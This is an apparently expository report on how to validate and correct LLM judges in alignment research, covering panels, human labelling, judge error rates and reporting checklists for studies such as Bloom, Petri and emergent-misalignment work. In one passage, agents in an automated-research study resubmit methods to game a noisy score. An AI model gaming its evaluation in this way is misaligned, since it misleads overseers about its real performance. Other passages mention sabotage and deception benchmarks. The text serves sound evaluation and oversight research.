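A majority vote is a particularly poor choice when every judge is too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of those comments were invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hides this weakness, because such a judge is still right on about 91% of comments.

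If 14 judges each caught 25% of invalid comments independently, only about 4% of those comments would be flagged by at least half of the judges. The actual figure was 19%, because some mistakes were easy for many judges to detect. But all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments, so no voting rule could have caught those.

The researchers compared several ways of estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid:

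| Method | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority, with missing verdicts | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing most missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any 4 of the 14 judges | 2.8 |
| Regression, with five labelled models | 1.2 |

About 10% of the verdicts were missing at first, mostly because the judges had not followed the required format. Repairing these records reduced the error of the majority vote by two-thirds.

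The veto still caught only 31% of invalid comments. Its estimate was close because it also rejected 4.5% of valid comments, which offset most of the invalid ones it accepted. At those rates, the two errors cancel when 94% of the feedback is valid, and five of the six labelled models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. For a model with only 80% valid feedback, the same veto would give an estimate of 90%. The method also depends on human labels, which Jain and colleagues used to find that four was the best number of votes for a veto.

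The regression fits the raw-rate formula to all the judges and models at once. It estimates 42 unknowns (one accuracy for each of the 14 models and two error rates for each judge) from 196 observed rates. Without any labelled models, it was off by up to 15.8 points, because lenient judges and good models produce similar verdicts. With one labelled model it matched the veto, and more labels reduced the error further.

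The last two rows of the table aren't quite comparable. The veto's 2.8 points is its largest error across six models, while the regression's 1.2 points is its average error over six tests, each using five labelled models to predict the sixth. The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, as shared calibration does. The veto's results suggest that this was not true here. At its average error rates, its estimate for GPT-4, whose feedback was valid only 86.5% of the time, should have been about 5 points too high, but none of its estimates was off by more than 2.8.

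### Sending disagreements to people

Even if a panel's majority is no better than its best member, disagreement within the panel can show which items people should check. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% when it wasn't. The 681 disputed items contained 251 of the majority's 280 errors. Having people label all of those items would have raised accuracy from 72% to 97%, but they made up two-thirds of the test. All nine judges agreed on the other 29 errors, so disagreement could not have revealed them.

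A single judge's confidence can also trigger a review. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge, accepts its verdict only if the judge is confident enough, and passes other cases to stronger models. It sets the required confidence so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user chooses. On some Chatbot Arena comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of cases. Some of its reliability comes from leaving the other cases undecided, so a team that wants a rate for all outputs still needs labels for those.

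Passing cases to another model helps only if that model doesn't make the same confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models, even at high effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of cheaper, specialised judges, so combining the two brought little improvement.

If people label only the disputed outputs, the overall rate will still include every mistake the judges agree on. The team should also label a random sample of the outputs the judges agree on, and weight the labels to correct for the unequal sampling. In Kohli's example, the team could label all 681 disputed items and a random 50 of the other 319, counting each of the 50 as 6.4 items.

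### Using a panel as the judge

Agreement between judges can't replace these checks. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models score answers from 32 others. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. Sharing the structure of a rubric alone produced 62% of their total agreement, so judges can agree because they respond to the same surface features.

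If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, their thousand verdicts are still evidence about only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs that tested whether an answer stays on topic. In 28% of those sets, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair once did not.

The simplest way to calibrate a panel is to fix its members and voting rule, treat it as one judge, and count the errors in its final verdicts. The team shouldn't calculate the panel's error rates from its members' rates, because that would also require knowing which errors the members share.

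The share of judges that flag an output can also serve as the judge score in PPI++, which needs no assumption about whether the judges err independently. For k similar judges, the squared correlation between the panel's average and the human label, which determines the gain, is

ρ² for one judge × k / [1 + (k − 1) × s]

where s is the correlation between two judges' verdicts. This differs from the correlation between their errors, because even judges that err independently tend to flag the same misaligned outputs. In the worked example, one judge makes 400 human labels worth 552. Three judges with independent errors would have an s of 0.30 and make the labels worth about 824. If s were 0.7, the labels would be worth about 610. At a cent per verdict, the two extra judges would cost $88 and replace about 58 more labels, which would cost $116 at $2 each.

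## How do alignment studies validate their judges, and what should they report?

Some alignment researchers check their judges' verdicts against a random sample of human labels, some read a few dozen outputs, and others only compare judges with one another. Even after a careful check, studies often report the judge's raw score as their main result.

### The emergent misalignment judge

A judge prompt from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues has become a standard way to measure emergent misalignment, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes it as widely adopted. The judge rates alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, as Liu and colleagues' judge did. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, also applies nearly the same thresholds as they did. Each score is an average over the judge's 20 most probable tokens, weighted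 by probability.

These studies use the same judge prompt with different models. *Position* uses GPT-4o mini, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses GPT-4o, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* uses GPT-5.6 Luna. A judge's error rates depend on both the model and the prompt, so validating one of these judges tells us little about the other two. The Luna study reports that its results hold at other thresholds, but a judge that scores a certain kind of response wrongly may well misclassify it at every threshold.

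The definition varies too. Suppose researchers train a model on risky financial advice and then ask it how to make a quick buck. A reckless answer is misaligned and coherent, but it is what they trained the model to give, so it isn't evidence that the misbehaviour has spread. The GPT-4o study therefore adds a third condition, that the response falls outside the subject of the training data, and checks this with a second classifier prompt, which has its own error rates.

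Liu and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and published its sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.99). The results in *Position* show why other studies should do the same.

The researchers trained models on two harmless but unusual sets of preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, and collected 150 responses to each of eight questions. For the aesthetic training, the judge rated 918 of the 1,200 responses as coherent and 54 of those (5.9%) as misaligned. For the scatological training, it rated 47 of 1,039 coherent responses (4.5%) as misaligned. The researchers conclude that harmless training data can cause emergent misalignment.

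The description of the method gives no error rates for the judge, so we can't correct these figures. We can calculate what the correction would give for different values of the missing specificity. This table assumes a sensitivity of 0.85:

| Judge's specificity | Corrected rate, aesthetic preferences | Corrected rate, scatological preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
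| 0.97 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.1% | below zero |

If the judge is as specific as the one Liu and colleagues tested, correcting for its errors barely changes the finding. If it wrongly flags one acceptable response in twenty, those errors account for most or all of the finding. Sensitivity matters much less because it affects the estimated size of the effect but not whether there is one. At a specificity of 0.99, lowering sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.60 raises the first estimate from 5.8% to 8.3%.

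The judge's specificity might well be lower on these outputs than on ordinary ones, since a model trained to like scatological things may write crude but harmless answers that the judge flags as misaligned. Running the judge on the model before that training would give an upper limit for the judge's false-alarm rate on normal answers, but not on crude ones. The easiest useful check is for people to read the 54 flagged responses. If they confirmed 50 of them, at least 5.4% of the coherent responses in that sample would be misaligned, however many others the judge had missed.

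### Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. One model writes scenarios, plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

Gupta and colleagues repeatedly revised their judge's instructions after reading its mistakes. Once the instructions were final, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores from eleven judge models with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Finishing the judge before labelling the test transcripts is good practice, but they point out that they had refined the instructions on these two models' mistakes, which probably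 raised both correlations. Picking the best of eleven models on the same 40 transcripts also makes the winner's correlation slightly too high.

The researchers chose the 40 transcripts from across the range of scores rather than at random, which raises the correlation. Suppose a judge's scores differ from people's by random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 3, the linear correlation is 0.89. If nearly all the transcripts are harmless and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the same judge's correlation is 0.55.

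A rank correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift in the scores, which here could turn every 6 into a 7 and raise the elicitation rate. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues sorted the scores into low, medium and high. They found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most on low and high scores, and saw no pattern in the few large disagreements. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to estimate error rates for any of them.

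The published elicitation rates for 16 models and four behaviours are not corrected for judge error. The error bars show how much the rate varied between three sets of 100 transcripts. Because Opus 4.1 judged all three sets, the error bars don't reflect any mistakes it makes consistently.

A second test used models with known behaviour. The researchers told a model to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid that instruction from the judge. They then compared the scores with those of the same model without the instruction. The scores clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that the tool can detect a large difference, but it doesn't establish whether an elicitation rate of 20% should have been 10%, or whether a five-point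 gap between two models is real.

### Petri and the studies built on it

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a broader tool, in which an auditor model tries many scenarios on a target and a judge scores the transcripts on 36 dimensions by default. Its section on the judge does not compare the judge's scores with human labels. The section calls the default judge's performance "fairly reasonable", says the overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, and advises users to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts they have reviewed themselves.

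That advice matters more now than it did when Petri launched. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, develops Petri, which now includes Bloom.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) rely on judges at several points in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents tried to raise scores on public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues then tested the best methods with Petri.

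Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the reference labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour. This would catch a badly broken benchmark, but even finding no grading errors in 25 responses would be consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. When a benchmark depended on a specially trained judge, they sometimes substituted a stronger model and confirmed that it reproduced the original grading, which shows agreement with the old judge, not with people. For the Petri tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the description of these audits includes no measure of agreement with human labels.

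Nobody used the Petri scores to choose among methods in the main experiments, which is a useful safeguard. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 optimised Petri scores while improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model reached 65%, close to the released model's 72%. That result is harder to interpret because the search might have selected training data that suits the judge as well as data that improves behaviour. A blind human comparison of transcripts from the two models would help distinguish these effects.

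The study also found agents exploiting noise in a score. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. Only one such attempt reached the top three for its failure. Honest searches also benefit from luck. The researchers note that their best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

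### Checks on the comparison itself

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of how an auditor's instructions affect its findings, uses three judges from different companies and reports how well they agree. This is better than trusting a single unchecked judge, but as the section on panels explained, judges can agree because they share mistakes, so agreement figures can't replace human labels.

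*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which tests whether telling models to pursue profit leads to alignment failures, has one of the better human checks. A panel of judges scored 3,600 trials, and two people labelled a random sample of 100, balanced across the experimental conditions and covering all eight models. The main result depends on whether responses were permissive. For that label, the panel's kappa was 0.71 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.68 between the two annotators.

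This shows that the panel is about as consistent with people as they are with each other. But the main result is a difference of 6.8 percentage points, and 100 labels are too few to show that the panel errs equally in the conditions being compared. Suppose the panel and a person disagree on 10% of the verdicts, and the labels are split evenly between two conditions. The estimated difference in the panel's bias between the conditions would then have a margin of error of about 12 points, nearly twice the effect. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,700 labels.

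The researchers also had the panel score all the trials again without seeing the models' reasoning. The effect barely changed, falling from 6.8 to 6.7 points, which makes it unlikely that talk of profit in the reasoning swayed the judges. A test like this needs no human labels and can rule out one specific bias, but not a bias that comes from the answers themselves.

### What correction does to a published judge

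*The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. Unusually, it reports enough to reconstruct the judge's confusion matrix. Five raters labelled 73 responses between them and found 9 sycophantic. The judge flagged 6 of those 9 and none of the other 64, which gives the reported kappa of 0.78, or "substantial agreement".

With a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 1, the Rogan-Gladen correction multiplies every raw rate by 1.5. Suppose this judge flagged 100 responses in a new set of 1,000:

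| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | 10% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| Corrected rate | 15% | 7.9% to 24.1% |

The corrected interval, which uses Lang and Reiczigel's adjustment, is more than four times as wide as the uncorrected one. Three-fifths of its variance comes from the judge's sensitivity, which was estimated from nine responses. Readers cannot tell from the kappa alone that the judge undercounts by a third, or that the true rate could plausibly be double the reported one.

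Even this interval is too optimistic. The sample was stratified, so the error rates need weights if some kinds of response were more likely to be selected. The paper also discloses that the raters weren't independent of its author. It withdraws an earlier claim about agreement between raters and replaces it with a kappa of 0.58 for the yes-or-no verdict. On the five-point severity scale, the paper's main focus, the average kappa between raters is only 0.21. No correction can make an average severity score reliable when people agree this little about what the scores mean.

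Judges of jailbroken outputs can err in the other direction. In the *SARSteer* study, the judge made 43 false alarms and 3 misses on 500 responses. If those responses were a random sample of the outputs being measured, PPI would lower the overall attack success rate by 8 points, for example from 40% to 32%, with a margin of error of 2.6 points from the human-labelled sample. Subtracting the same 8 points from each defence's rate would be wrong, because a defence that makes the model refuse more often also produces more refusals that the judge can misclassify.

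### Why these measurements are hard

Measuring rare behaviour is the most obvious difficulty, because even if the judge rarely raises false alarms, they can account for the whole result. Alignment studies also have three problems that mostly don't arise in a medical test for one disease.

Petri's transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about an hour and a half to read 30,000 tokens, so labelling 400 transcripts of that length would take about 600 hours. Petri's judge first extracts quotations and then bases its summary on them, which Anthropic found makes it invent fewer details. People can confirm a flag quickly by checking those quotations, but finding a problem the judge missed still means reading the whole transcript.

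A judge's error rates can also change with conversation length. Chen, Wen and Kirchner score a conversation by the worst behaviour anywhere in it. If a judge independently had a 1% chance of misreading each harmless turn as harmful, it would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless one-turn conversations, 5% of five-turn ones and 18% of twenty-turn ones. A measured rise in misbehaviour with length could therefore come partly from the judge's errors, so studies should check the judge against labels for each length separately.

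The second problem is that people disagree about what counts as misaligned behaviour. Anthropic calls it "inherently subjective and context dependent" and expects reasonable people to define it differently. Petri's judges sometimes flagged a transcript as misaligned when the scoring instructions ruled that out. Adding other categories, such as "disappointing behavior", sometimes reduced this. Arawjo advises using a judge only if people would reach at least "substantial agreement" with each other, and otherwise labelling everything by hand or with a trusted automatic measure. This advice is not enough when the behaviour is contested, because labelling every output by hand doesn't settle the definition. It is probably too strict for rare behaviour, because even accurate labellers can have a low kappa when few outputs show the behaviour.

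Finally, the judge may be related to the model it grades. In Bloom's benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 judged several other Claude models. In Petri's first results, the judges were two Claude models, two OpenAI models and one Google model. Anthropic found slight evidence that some of them favoured models from their own family, and averaged over all five judges to reduce the effect.

Averaging scores across judges reduces favouritism, but some model families still benefit more than others. Suppose every judge scores its own family 0.05 too favourably on Petri's scale from 0 to 1. The average score is then 0.02 too favourable for Claude and OpenAI models, 0.01 too favourable for Google's, and unaffected for models from xAI or Moonshot. The two models that came out safest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, belong to the families with two judges each. The differences between models may be much larger than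 any such bias, so this is no reason to reject the ranking. To check for the bias, a study should label some transcripts from every family and publish the judge's errors for each.

### Official guidance and two reporting lists

Arawjo cites an estimate that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call for confidence intervals and for "error mitigation" when a study uses a judge. Arawjo considers such calls necessary but says that they often don't recommend a method. A team could therefore satisfy a request for a confidence interval by putting one around the biased raw rate.

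Arawjo and Fiedler give the two most detailed lists of what researchers should report. Both ask how the team chose its labelled outputs, how it corrected the result and how uncertain that result is. Only Arawjo asks for the judge's exact version and prompt, the raters' recruitment and agreement, and evidence that nobody tuned the judge on the calibration labels. Only Fiedler asks for sensitivity and specificity, the difference in J between models, and which sources of randomness the interval covers.

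They also summarise the judge differently, Arawjo by ρ² and Fiedler by J. Neither list includes the confusion matrix, which gives both statistics for yes-or-no verdicts from a random sample, so the merged list asks for it instead:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The quantity being estimated, and whether the figure is raw or corrected | A reader can't otherwise tell a judge's rate from an estimate of the true rate |
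| The judge's version, prompt, settings and threshold, and whether it shares a developer with any model it grades | The error rates apply only to that combination, and they may differ for related models |
| Who labelled the outputs, under what rule, whether they saw the verdicts, how often they disagreed and how the team resolved it | These labels define the true rate |
| How many outputs people labelled, how the team sampled them, which model they came from, and whether any helped to tune the judge | Every correction depends on the sample, and reused tuning labels make the judge look too good |
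| The confusion matrix for each model or condition | It shows the direction of the errors and any difference between the conditions |
| The raw rate, the corrected rate, the method, and an interval with the uncertainty it covers | Readers can see how much of the result depends on the correction |
| For a comparison, the corrected difference with its own interval, and intervals for the differences in sensitivity and specificity | The judge's errors may not cancel, and J can hide differences that offset each other |
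| Any claim that the labels are too few or the judge too weak to support | A formula can't make up for missing information |

The last item follows Fiedler, who advises researchers to weaken a claim when the diagnostics look bad rather than pick the estimator that gives the most favourable result. It also applies to a study that has no human labels. For the aesthetic preferences in *Position*, this sentence would be enough: "The judge flagged 5.9% of coherent responses; we have not measured its false-alarm rate, and a rate of about 6% would account for all the flags."

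A results paragraph for the worked example could cover the whole list in fewer than 300 words. The judge's name, the details about the annotators and the size of the tuning set are invented:

> We estimate that 5.0% of the model's responses were misaligned (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 7.2%). Judge X, version 2, flagged 484 of 4,000 responses (12.1%), but this raw rate includes many false alarms. To correct it, we drew another 400 responses at random from the same source. Two annotators labelled them under a fixed rule without seeing the judge's verdicts. They disagreed on 15 (kappa 0.63), and a third annotator decided those cases. We had written the judge's prompt using 100 other responses, and the judge and the model under test come from different developers. The judge flagged 18 of the 20 responses that people labelled misaligned and 30 of the 380 labelled acceptable, so its sensitivity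 was 0.90 (exact 95% interval 0.68 to 0.99) and its specificity 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95). We combined the labels and verdicts using PPI++ with an estimated weight of 0.34, which gave about the same precision as 550 human labels. The human labels alone give 5.0% (2.9% to 7.1%). Our interval accounts for sampling error in both sets of responses, but not for errors in the human labels. It is approximate because the annotators found only two misaligned responses that the judge had missed. We do not compare this rate with those of other models because we have not labelled their responses. The appendix gives the labelling rule and the judge's full prompt and settings.
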